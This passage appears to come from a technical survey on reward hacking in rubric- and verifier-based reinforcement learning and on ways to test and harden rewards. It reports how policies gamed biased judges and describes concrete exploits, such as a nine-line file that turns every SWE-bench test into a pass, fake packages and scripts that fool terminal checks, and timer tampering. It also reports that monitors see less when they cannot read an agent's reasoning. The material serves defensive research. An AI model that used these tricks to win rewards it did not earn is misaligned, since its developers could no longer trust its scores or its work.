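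The 65% figure covers only new credits, so it does not mean that two thirds of the reward was false. As a policy runs out of real improvements, a noisy judge's random changes of verdict account for a larger share of new credits. But random changes alone would not raise the training reward while the panel's score stayed flat.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the judge's error. In 36.0% of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, as in the essay on the crown's debts. In 34.6% the judge credited something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions hardly differed between the judges or over the course of training. The policy seems to have learned to write long answers that touched on more of what a criterion might mention. Because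 the proportions were so similar, it probably didn't settle on a single trick, as the policy that wrote only "Thought Process:" had done.

### Better judging of an incomplete rubric

A stronger judge reduced the damage, but the last column of the table is negative even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. In that medical run, panel members preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete (+1.07 points) but less accurate (−0.85), relevant (−1.10) and concise (−2.91).

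The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. As the answers got longer, they made more claims, including more false ones.

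The instructions for judging without a rubric probably widened the gap. The judge models were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the style that training had produced. Language models gave all these verdicts, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once.

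A developer would not have seen the decline on HealthBench, where the same model's score rose to about 0.32 and stayed close to it. HealthBench also uses rubrics, with about 76% of the weight on things to include. A model that learns to include more can therefore improve on both the training reward and the benchmark while its answers get worse.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and compare the probability it gives each answer *o* with and without the rubric in its prompt:

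$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(o \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(o \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\big] \text{ per token}$$

As Δ approaches zero, what the policy writes without seeing the criteria gets closer to what it would write if it knew them. In both runs with GPT-4o-mini, Δ stopped improving within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. A plateau in Δ can show that training with a weak judge no longer improves how well the policy follows the rubric, but it can't show that the rubric is incomplete.

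### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows when the policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to remove this uncertainty. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second checks only for a chosen feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 to the reward if it finds it. The researchers record the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy starts to exploit the bonus.

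They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench conversations, with four biases for each: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

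| Task | What the judge favoured | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

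The untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4.

Within each task, the policy first exploited features that already correlated with good answers, probably because training reinforced both together. Self-praise, which correlated with poor answers, did the most damage but took the policy longest to exploit, so a developer who tested this judge for 300 steps would have missed its worst flaw. Egashira and colleagues likewise found that the most harmful triggers correlated with bad work.

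Another judge model may also fail to detect the damage. The self-praising model from the instruction task was much worse at following instructions than the model trained without a planted bias, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model (10.5 versus 8.5).

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language-model agent could find the start of exploitation from the training logs. The agent had access to prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, and narrowed down the step at which the change began. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the true start in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the format spread gradually. Monitors that read each step in isolation missed three of the six. Every run had one planted bias that the policy exploited,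 so the results don't show how often the agent would raise false alarms or how well it would work with several biases at once.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the judge's errors a less reliable source of reward. At each training step, a program drops a random 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria and scores the whole group of answers on the rest. Suppose a policy has learned to open every answer with a bulleted summary, which the judge accepts as "well-organized" whatever the content. The policy earns those points only on the steps that keep that criterion.

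The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as judge and checked them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter science model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600, when every answer reached the length limit. With about half the criteria dropped, the score peaked at 69.8% and ended near 53%. Averaged over the last 200 steps, dropout added 7.0 points in science and, depending on the model's size, up to 3.0 in medicine.

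Dropout takes one line of code and no extra calls to the judge, but it only slows the decline. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have produced a better model than training with dropout to the end. But a developer needs the expensive judge to find that peak.

Dropping criteria helps against faulty judging. In science, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but the stronger judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5% with dropout. Dropout can't supply a missing criterion, however, and dropping too many makes the rubric less complete. At a 60% dropout rate, the medical model did slightly worse than without dropout.

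Dropping criteria at random has less effect when some of them repeat. If two criteria check the same thing, dropping each independently half the time removes both only a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised scores further. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group, did worse than changing nothing.

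### Attacking the rubric before training

Omissions in a rubric have to be fixed in the rubric itself. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for finding them by deliberately writing bad answers. In one example, a user asks about the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

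One model writes an answer of this kind. A second model, which can't see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A third revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

RubricArmor measured a rubric's quality by how often it gave the better of two responses the higher score. Its own rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The figure fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out the bad answers.

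The researchers also trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 user queries, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Some margins were small. On a benchmark that corrects for length, Qwen3-4B's win rate was 42.4% with RubricArmor and 41.7% with the one-go rubrics. The researchers didn't measure reward hacking directly during these runs.

Repairing each rubric takes several rounds of model calls, done once before training. The repairs mainly fix faulty rubrics, but they can also help a weak judge, because each revised criterion has to state the facts needed to apply it. No series of repairs can list every possible mistake. For example, a rubric that penalises putting Paris in Asia may still accept a wrong population. If the model that confirms flaws is mistaken, the revision may also penalise good answers.

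### Letting a program check what it can

A program can mark many rubric criteria without a judge's opinion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at Huawei used rubrics to train a model to answer questions about images. About 61% of the criteria concerned a value, such as a number, a time or a piece of text. For these, a language model extracted the value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compared the two. A judge marked the remaining criteria.

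The team tested this on answers that deserved no credit. With the program's check, the false positive rate fell from 15.1% to 11.5% on answers that never stated a final choice, and from 21.2% to 18.0% on answers written to deceive the grader. The gains are modest because a language model still has to find the value in the answer. The deceptive answers passed 21.4% of the criteria that a program checked. This rose to 27.6% when that model could see the correct value, apparently because it sometimes copied the correct value instead of taking one from the answer.

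This remedy works only against faulty judging. Someone has to supply the correct values and write a comparison for each type, and the Huawei team also trained its own grading model. A separate part of the team's reward addresses a fault in the rubric, which is that points for minor criteria can hide a serious failure. It sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion.

Essays have fewer criteria of this kind. A program can count the words or confirm that a quotation appears in the cited source, but it can't check whether the quotation supports the argument.

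### The alternative to a rubric

Without a rubric, developers usually reward open-ended work using a learned model of human preferences or a judge's single overall score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites theoretical and experimental work in which checklists of separate requirements consistently beat reward models that give one score. Policies also exploit preference models, so DeepSeek used its own preference model for only 400 steps.

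A rubric also makes failures easier to find. If a policy exploits the reward, the developer can see which criteria the judge wrongly credited and rewrite them, whereas with only an overall score they would just see that it rose. Much open-ended work also has objective parts, such as whether a report answers all of a client's questions or whether a schedule double-books a room.

Training on a flawed reward can improve a model. In CHERRL, two of the three health models that exploited their judge still scored above the untrained model, but below the one trained without a planted bias.

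The experiments may also understate how well rubrics can work. Rubric Dropout and the study by Mahmoud and colleagues both used RubricHub, a collection of model-written rubrics, for training. Mehta and colleagues cite a study in which human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones with the same judge. Having experts write the rubrics is unlikely to remove the problem entirely, since physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics and most of the weight in those is also for things a response should include.

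### Judging research proposals

A research proposal can satisfy a rubric that requires a hypothesis, a control group and a budget, and still be pointless. Whether an idea is worth pursuing is a matter of judgement, so a developer might have experts choose the better proposal in each of many pairs, then reward the policy with a judge model that imitates their choices. If the judge matches the experts on 60 of 100 new pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the judge may be little better than a coin toss, and the policy may learn almost nothing about quality from its rewards.

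Disagreement among the experts limits any reward built on their labels, including one from a much better judge. Suppose that two experts agree on 77% of the pairs, that each pair really does contain a better proposal, and that every expert independently picks it with probability *a*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.77$$

which gives *a* ≈ 0.87. About 13% of one expert's labels would then be wrong, and a perfect judge would match only 87% of them. A judge that matched more would have learned that expert's quirks. Random errors at this rate would mostly slow training, and taking the majority view of three experts would reduce them to about 5%.

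Experts' disagreements about research are probably systematic rather than random. One expert may favour work that explains how models compute their answers, while another may favour work that tests what models do. A majority vote then shows which preference is more common, not which proposal is better. If most labellers share a preference, the policy will learn to write proposals that suit it, just as a triage policy would learn a bias shared by the nurses who label its cases.

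A developer could keep only the pairs on which nearly all the experts agree. Those labels are cleaner, but they leave out the contested proposals, where good judgement is most useful. The developer could instead reward the policy for predicting how the experts will split, using the squared-error reward that suits risk estimates in triage. That reward could be faithful to the task of forecasting expert opinion, but the opinions are themselves forecasts of how the research would turn out. Checking them would require funding both proposals in a pair and waiting for the results.

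## How to test a reward before training on it

A developer can find many faults in a verifier within days, before training anything. This table lists the tests roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What a failure reveals | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score the starting state, a do-nothing run and a reference solution | The verifier pays for no work, or rejects the solution its author had in mind | Every other output |
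| Score many different correct outputs | False negatives | Correct outputs that nobody collected |
| Score wrong outputs that a program or a model made on purpose | False positives | Tricks that the attacker missed |
| Audit a random sample of the policy's accepted outputs | How often the current policy earns false rewards | What the policy will do after more training |

### Empty runs and reference solutions

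*UI-Mate* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent trained an agent to operate ordinary desktop software. After each run, a program inspects the state of the computer and returns a reward *R* of 0 or 1. Tencent uses a task for training only if

$$R(\text{starting state}) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad R(\text{reference final state}) = 1$$

Suppose the agent has to turn a folder of receipts into a spreadsheet of monthly totals. The verifier must reject the untouched folder and accept a finished spreadsheet that the developer knows is correct.

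A developer can test a reward with an agent that stops immediately, grading it with the whole process, including any check on the agent's messages. Such an agent earned the reward on many of tau-bench's airline tasks. If doing nothing produces the right final state, the developer has to require something else, such as a record that the agent looked up the booking.

Passing these checks shows only that the parts of a task agree with one another. If one model writes both the reference spreadsheet and the verifier, it may sort the receipts by file date instead of purchase date in both, and the check will pass. To make such shared mistakes less likely, Tencent has a separate model write the verifier from the task description, without seeing the steps that produced the reference solution.

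Tencent then adds two probes for each task. The verifier must reject a *hard negative*, which is a plausible but wrong result, such as a spreadsheet that leaves out one December receipt. It must also accept an *alternative positive*, which is a correct result that differs from the reference, such as a spreadsheet with the months in columns instead of rows. The verifier gives a separate verdict on each requirement, which makes it easier to find the cause of an error. After any repair, Tencent runs the original check and both probes again.

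### Correct outputs in unfamiliar forms

Testing a verifier on one alternative solution covers little of what a policy might write. For short answers, a program can produce thousands of variants that are guaranteed to keep the same meaning, as in the audit of four mathematics checkers. For longer outputs, a developer can collect substantively different solutions from several models and people, confirm that they are correct without relying on the verifier, and run the verifier on all of them.

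The collection should include solutions to hard problems, because a test on easy ones can hide how often a judge rejects correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite results in which judges working without an answer key rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

Testing a verifier on correct outputs also helps keep developers from misreading a low false-positive rate. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested an open-source validator on 80 faulty tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. The validator accepted none of them, an apparently perfect score, but it had failed to parse any of them. The set contained no correct tool calls, so it was impossible to tell from the results whether the validator was strict or simply rejected everything. Ray therefore recommends reporting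 a verifier's error rates together with the number of outputs it could parse.

### Fuzzing the verifier

Fuzzing is a standard way to test software by feeding it large numbers of strange inputs. Ray applied it to verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short Python functions. For each task, a program generates completions with a known fault, such as two contradictory final answers, a tool call with the wrong recipient, or a function that prints the expected result without returning it. Two versions of the verifier, one with common bugs and one with stricter rules, score each completion. The developer can then investigate the completions that the buggy version accepts and the strict one rejects.

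The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong functions, while the strict ones accepted none. These rates don't measure how common such bugs are, because Ray wrote the buggy verifiers to contain them. The strict verifiers may also still accept wrong outputs that weren't in the test. How much each repair achieved is a more useful result.

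| Verifier | Wrong outputs accepted as Ray added each check |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% at first; 23% after requiring a marked final answer; still 23% after a check for contradictions; 0% after tightening the numerical tolerance |
| Tool calls | 87% at first; 75% after checking the tool's name; 37% after checking its arguments; 25% after rejecting extra fields; 12% after rejecting duplicate fields; 0% after requiring nothing but the tool call |
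| Python functions | 55% at first; 26% after ignoring printed text; 0% after adding hidden tests |

A policy can find bugs like these without seeing the verifier's code. Ray repeatedly drew completions from a fixed pool and observed only the reward. This search found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials on arithmetic and 98 of 100 on tool calls. When a simple search program kept and varied the arithmetic completions that scored best, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of the completions were correct by the strict rules. The pool already contained the exploits, so a language model might take much longer to find them.

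Ray also ran 100 arithmetic completions through Math-Verify, the library whose settings mattered so much in the audit of mathematics checkers. It accepted all 40 correct completions and 10 of the 60 that Ray had labelled wrong. Those ten contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them is an error depends on whether the developer requires a marked answer. A stricter checker rejected all ten and still accepted all 40 correct completions, but it could read only 76 of the 100 completions, compared with 90 for Math-Verify.

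### Models as attackers

Fuzzing covers the kinds of mistake its author thought of. An attacker model can invent others, and it can work on tasks too varied for templates. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) instructed three frontier models to pass 1,968 terminal tasks without solving them. The models could not see the verifier's code, and they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

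One task was to configure a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process with the right name, or replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. Blocking one of these tricks would still have let agents use the other two.

A judge model read the record of each passing run to check whether it was a hack. It classified 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks and the rest as honest solutions, so counting every success by an attacker as a hack would have overstated the problem. The researchers then checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no mistakes.

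The number of hackable tasks depends on how researchers count them. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which released the hacks as a dataset two months earlier, lists 331. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a later paper by an overlapping group, counts 409 out of 1,860, the figure mentioned earlier for coding agents. All three report the same 3,632 hacking runs. The 108 duplicates among the 1,968 tasks explain little of the difference. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. Roth and colleagues used the next release of that benchmark, in which its maintainers had revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review.

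Judges are a weaker check on a trained policy than on an attacker that writes out its plans, because a policy that learned to hack from rewards may never write that it is cheating. Bercovich and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as a detector, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it saw only the agent's actions.

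*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that avoids the need for a judge. A coding agent reads a benchmark's code, lists its weaknesses, and writes a program that tries to get the highest score without attempting any task. The agent then runs this program through the benchmark's official entry point, using only actions a model could take during a normal evaluation. Because the program does none of the work, any credit it receives is false.

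BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them. On SWE-bench Verified, it needed only a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every test result to a pass. BenchJack has access to all the code, which a policy normally doesn't, so its scores show that exploits exist but not whether a policy would find them. Rajan's comparison of two attackers on software fixes showed that the choice of attacker matters just as much for individual tasks.

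### Attack, repair, and attack again

One round of repairs can give false reassurance. After a coding agent patched the ten benchmarks, almost all of BenchJack's original exploits failed. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. The other six had deeper faults, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. Wang and colleagues argue that developers have to redesign such systems, because a patch can't move the grader out of the agent's reach.

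Zhong and colleagues automated the repairs with three models. A hacker looks for a way to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the verifier to block it, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that the verifier still accepts a real solution. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which helps a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might otherwise find first.

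Their experiment on KernelBench, where a model writes fast code for graphics processors, shows why the solver matters. Many of the hacks tamper with the timer or slow down the reference program, so the researchers counted an attack as successful if it produced a reported speed-up of at least 12 times. The loop reduced the success rate of attacks based on published exploits from 62% to zero. But to save money, the researchers had used the reference solution in place of a solver model. The reference didn't use a common method of loading custom code, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that method along with the hacks. The finished verifier rejected all 99 honest submissions in the test. After a further repair, it accepted nearly all of them again, and the attacks still failed.

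On 77 terminal tasks, where a model did act as the solver, a stronger attacker's success rate fell from 39% to 17%. The repaired verifiers also accepted fewer honest attempts, 65% instead of 76%. In one task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that blocked faked results but also rejected solutions that had legitimately changed the model's objective.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* improves on this design. The method first moves the verifier into a separate sandbox and copies over only the files specified in the task. A small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then plays all the roles in the loop. A repair must pass three checks: a review for weakened tests, a replay of known correct solutions, and a fresh attempt by a solver that has seen neither the solutions nor the verifier. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, attacked 102 terminal tasks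 at each stage.

| State of the verifier | Honest attempts accepted | Attacks that worked, no hints | Attacks that worked, given published exploits | Attacks that worked, given the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| In a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| After the loop without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

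Moving the verifier accounts for most of the improvement against attackers who can't read its code, and it doesn't require a clever search. The verifier in the last row rejects more than a quarter of honest attempts, yet it would look safest to a developer who measured only attacks. Running a fresh solver caught errors that replaying stored solutions missed. After a repair in one task, the verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions but failed to copy a file that a new, equally valid solution needed.

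The last column suggests a risk for training. A policy doesn't normally see the verifier's code, but it makes far more attempts than an attacker in a test, so it could still find the flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol was both an attacker in the study and the judge of whether each attack was a real hack, so it judged its own hacks with the same blind spots it had as an attacker. None of these studies trained a policy on a repaired verifier to see whether reward hacking decreased.

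### Why training logs can't replace an audit

A developer might hope to skip some of this work by watching the training run for signs of trouble. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can be sure of finding accepted errors from the training record alone. Suppose a policy writes programs and a fixed set of tests decides the reward. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take two accounts of which programs are correct. In account A, every program that passes the tests is correct. In account B, some of the passing programs crash on inputs that no test covers. Both accounts agree that every rejected program is wrong.
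2. Imagine one training run in a world where A is true and one where B is true, with the same starting model, prompts, tests, algorithm and random numbers.
3. Both runs draw the same prompt and write the same program. The tests return the same verdict, because they never use the inputs on which A and B disagree. The algorithm therefore makes the same update.
4. The two policies are still identical, so the next step goes the same way, and so does every later one. The complete records match, including the rewards, probabilities and gradients.
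5. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer in both worlds. If it raises an alarm, it is wrong in A, and if it stays silent, it is wrong in B.

Developers may know that some accepted programs are wrong without being able to tell which ones, because the record is consistent with any given accepted program being correct or wrong. Automatic corrections that rely only on the record have the same problem. If an update makes wrong programs rarer under one labeling that fits the record, it makes correct programs rarer under another in which the labels are swapped.

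The proof assumes that the verifier is fixed and has no false negatives. The second assumption simplifies the mathematics but isn't essential, since allowing false negatives only adds more accounts that fit the record. The result may not hold if a developer adds new tests during training, because those tests may distinguish A from B.

In practice, the proof's most important assumption is that the monitor knows nothing about the task beyond the record. Anyone who sees "Thought Process:" given as the whole answer to a mathematics problem can tell that it solves nothing, which rules out account A. Such knowledge of the task is how a language-model agent could find planted biases in the logs of rubric training. Moya and colleagues accept that monitors with this knowledge can work. The proof rules out a guarantee for every task, and monitors are most likely to fail on errors that look like good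 work.

An audit distinguishes between the two accounts by supplying a fact on which they differ. If an engineer runs an accepted program on a new input and it crashes, account A is false. If the program works, every account in which it fails on that input is false, but other accounts remain possible.

### Correcting training with audits

Audit results can also change the training itself. Let *g* be the direction in which the model's parameters move to raise the verifier's reward, and let *h* be the direction that makes the audited errors more likely. Moya and colleagues add a correction to each update:

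$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{h \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

The minus sign pushes the policy away from the errors, and λ sets the strength of the push. The term with *g* removes any part of the push that would change how often the verifier accepts an output. If the acceptance rate stays the same while errors become rarer, correct outputs must become more common.

They tested this on a small model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint always earned the reward. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter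 of them.

This result depends on favourable conditions. A program supplied the right answers, so the audits took no effort and were never wrong, and there was only one way to cheat. The theoretical guarantee also requires audits to cover every accepted error, although the experiment suggests that partial coverage can be enough. If errors were rare and of many kinds, a sample of audits would give a much noisier estimate of *h*.

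### How many outputs to audit

Suppose a developer draws 300 accepted outputs at random, experts check them, and all 300 are correct. If a share *e* of all accepted outputs were wrong, the chance of this result would be (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰. The chance is 5% when

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If a developer audits 300 randomly sampled outputs that the reward accepted and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the policy's accepted outputs are wrong. When an audit finds no errors, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs audited.

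| Audited outputs, all correct | Upper limit on the share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the experts find one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with three errors it is about 2.6%.

The calculation assumes that the audits are independent and accurate. If the 300 outputs are ten from each of 30 problems, and a faulty answer key spoils all ten for a problem, the sample gives little more information than 30 independent outputs. If the experts notice only half of the errors, the limit doubles to 2%.

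The limit also applies only to the policy that produced the outputs. Suppose one accepted output in 10,000 uses a trick that works on every problem. An audit of 300 accepted outputs has about a 3% chance of including an example. Training may make the trick common, as it did with the planted errors that a policy could trigger on purpose, so a developer has to repeat the audit during training. It also helps to audit outputs that look odd, such as very short ones or correct answers to problems the policy has never solved before, but outputs chosen this way must be counted separately from the random sample.

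### Better policies make harder mistakes

A verifier's error rate can rise as the policy improves, even when the policy does nothing to exploit the verifier. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested 15 models on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had the same models judge the solutions without an answer key. The judges were much worse at detecting errors from strong models than from weak ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. Harder problems don't seem to explain this, because judges' error-detection rate showed no clear trend with difficulty.

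*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern for individual steps in advanced mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than mistakes by the other two.

This evidence comes from judges that had no reference answer, and from comparisons between finished models. Nobody has yet measured the effect over a training run with an answer key or a test suite, and a program that compares numbers should be no more likely to accept a wrong number from a strong model than from a weak one. For judge models, though, an error rate measured on a weak model's outputs is probably too low. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that developers should measure false acceptances on the policy's own mistakes, because artificial errors or another model's errors may not include the mistakes that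 the policy tends to make and the verifier tends to overlook. Adding more judges from the same family doesn't solve this if they overlook the same mistakes.

Before training, the future policy doesn't exist. The closest substitute is the strongest model available, ideally one that has already trained on similar tasks.

### What to record

Gupta and Joshi found that studies of RLVR rarely describe the verifier well enough for anyone to reproduce its errors. They propose a reporting protocol, which developers could use equally well for their internal records.

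| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name, version and settings, how it extracts answers, which outputs it can handle, and separately the program that grades the final evaluation |
| Verifier errors | False positive and false negative rates with a margin of error, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether the errors follow a pattern; deliberate attacks on any judge model; how often the verifier gets an output it can't read |
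| Training | A trusted score next to the training reward; the final and the best checkpoint; success on one attempt and over several; variation between repeated runs |
| Evaluation | Results for more than one family of models; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model; results for each problem and category |
| Rewards without labels | How often the reward is right, as well as how often the model's guessed answer is right |
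| Data | Checked answer keys; examples from other models filtered by true success instead of the verifier's verdict; published verdicts and code |

Several of these items are available only after training starts, so a developer can't use the protocol alone to decide whether to train. Once training is under way, the trusted score is the most valuable item because it shows when the reward stops tracking real performance. The comparison with random rewards matters because some Qwen models improved on old benchmarks even when trained on rewards that carried no information.

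### After a failed test

When a reward fails a test, the best response depends on whether the problem is in the verifier's code, the task, or the limits of what a program can observe.

A developer can usually repair faults in the grading code, such as a numerical tolerance that is too loose, a grader that shares a workspace with the agent, or a proof checker that accepts extra axioms. It makes sense to start with the worst tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite the study of leaky Python tests, where repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false rewards. In another study they cite, stricter grading programs for agents cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering honest success. After each repair, the developer needs to rerun all the checks on the reward, starting with whether it accepts the reference solution. In Rajan's first attempt at repair, most of the model-written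 tests rejected the reference solution.

Some tasks cannot be verified in the environment where the agent works. Zhong and colleagues describe one that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the agent's container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no verifier there can tell them apart. The developer has to drop the task, move it to an environment where the difference is visible, or narrow it to "delete the file". Narrowing the task makes the reward more faithful, but the model learns less from it.

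When a program can check only part of a task, a developer can reward that part and measure the rest separately. For example, a developer could reward a support agent for correct refunds and have people rate the tone of a sample of its conversations. The ratings must stay out of the reward, or the policy will learn to optimize for them. If the tone gets worse as refunds improve, the developer has to stop training or change the mixture of training tasks.

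Stopping training early suits a reward that is useful at first and fails later, such as DeepSeek's preference reward. The right number of steps doesn't carry over from one run to another, as the experiments with biased rubric judges showed. A developer therefore needs to audit checkpoints at regular intervals and go back to the last one that passed.

If none of this works, people can decide the reward themselves after the verifier filters out clear failures. Suppose the policy writes 256 outputs per step and the verifier passes 32 of them. If experts spent ten minutes reviewing each of those 32, 500 steps would take them about 2,700 hours. That might be justified for a medical system, but most developers would do better to train on other tasks and have the experts spend their time examining the finished model.
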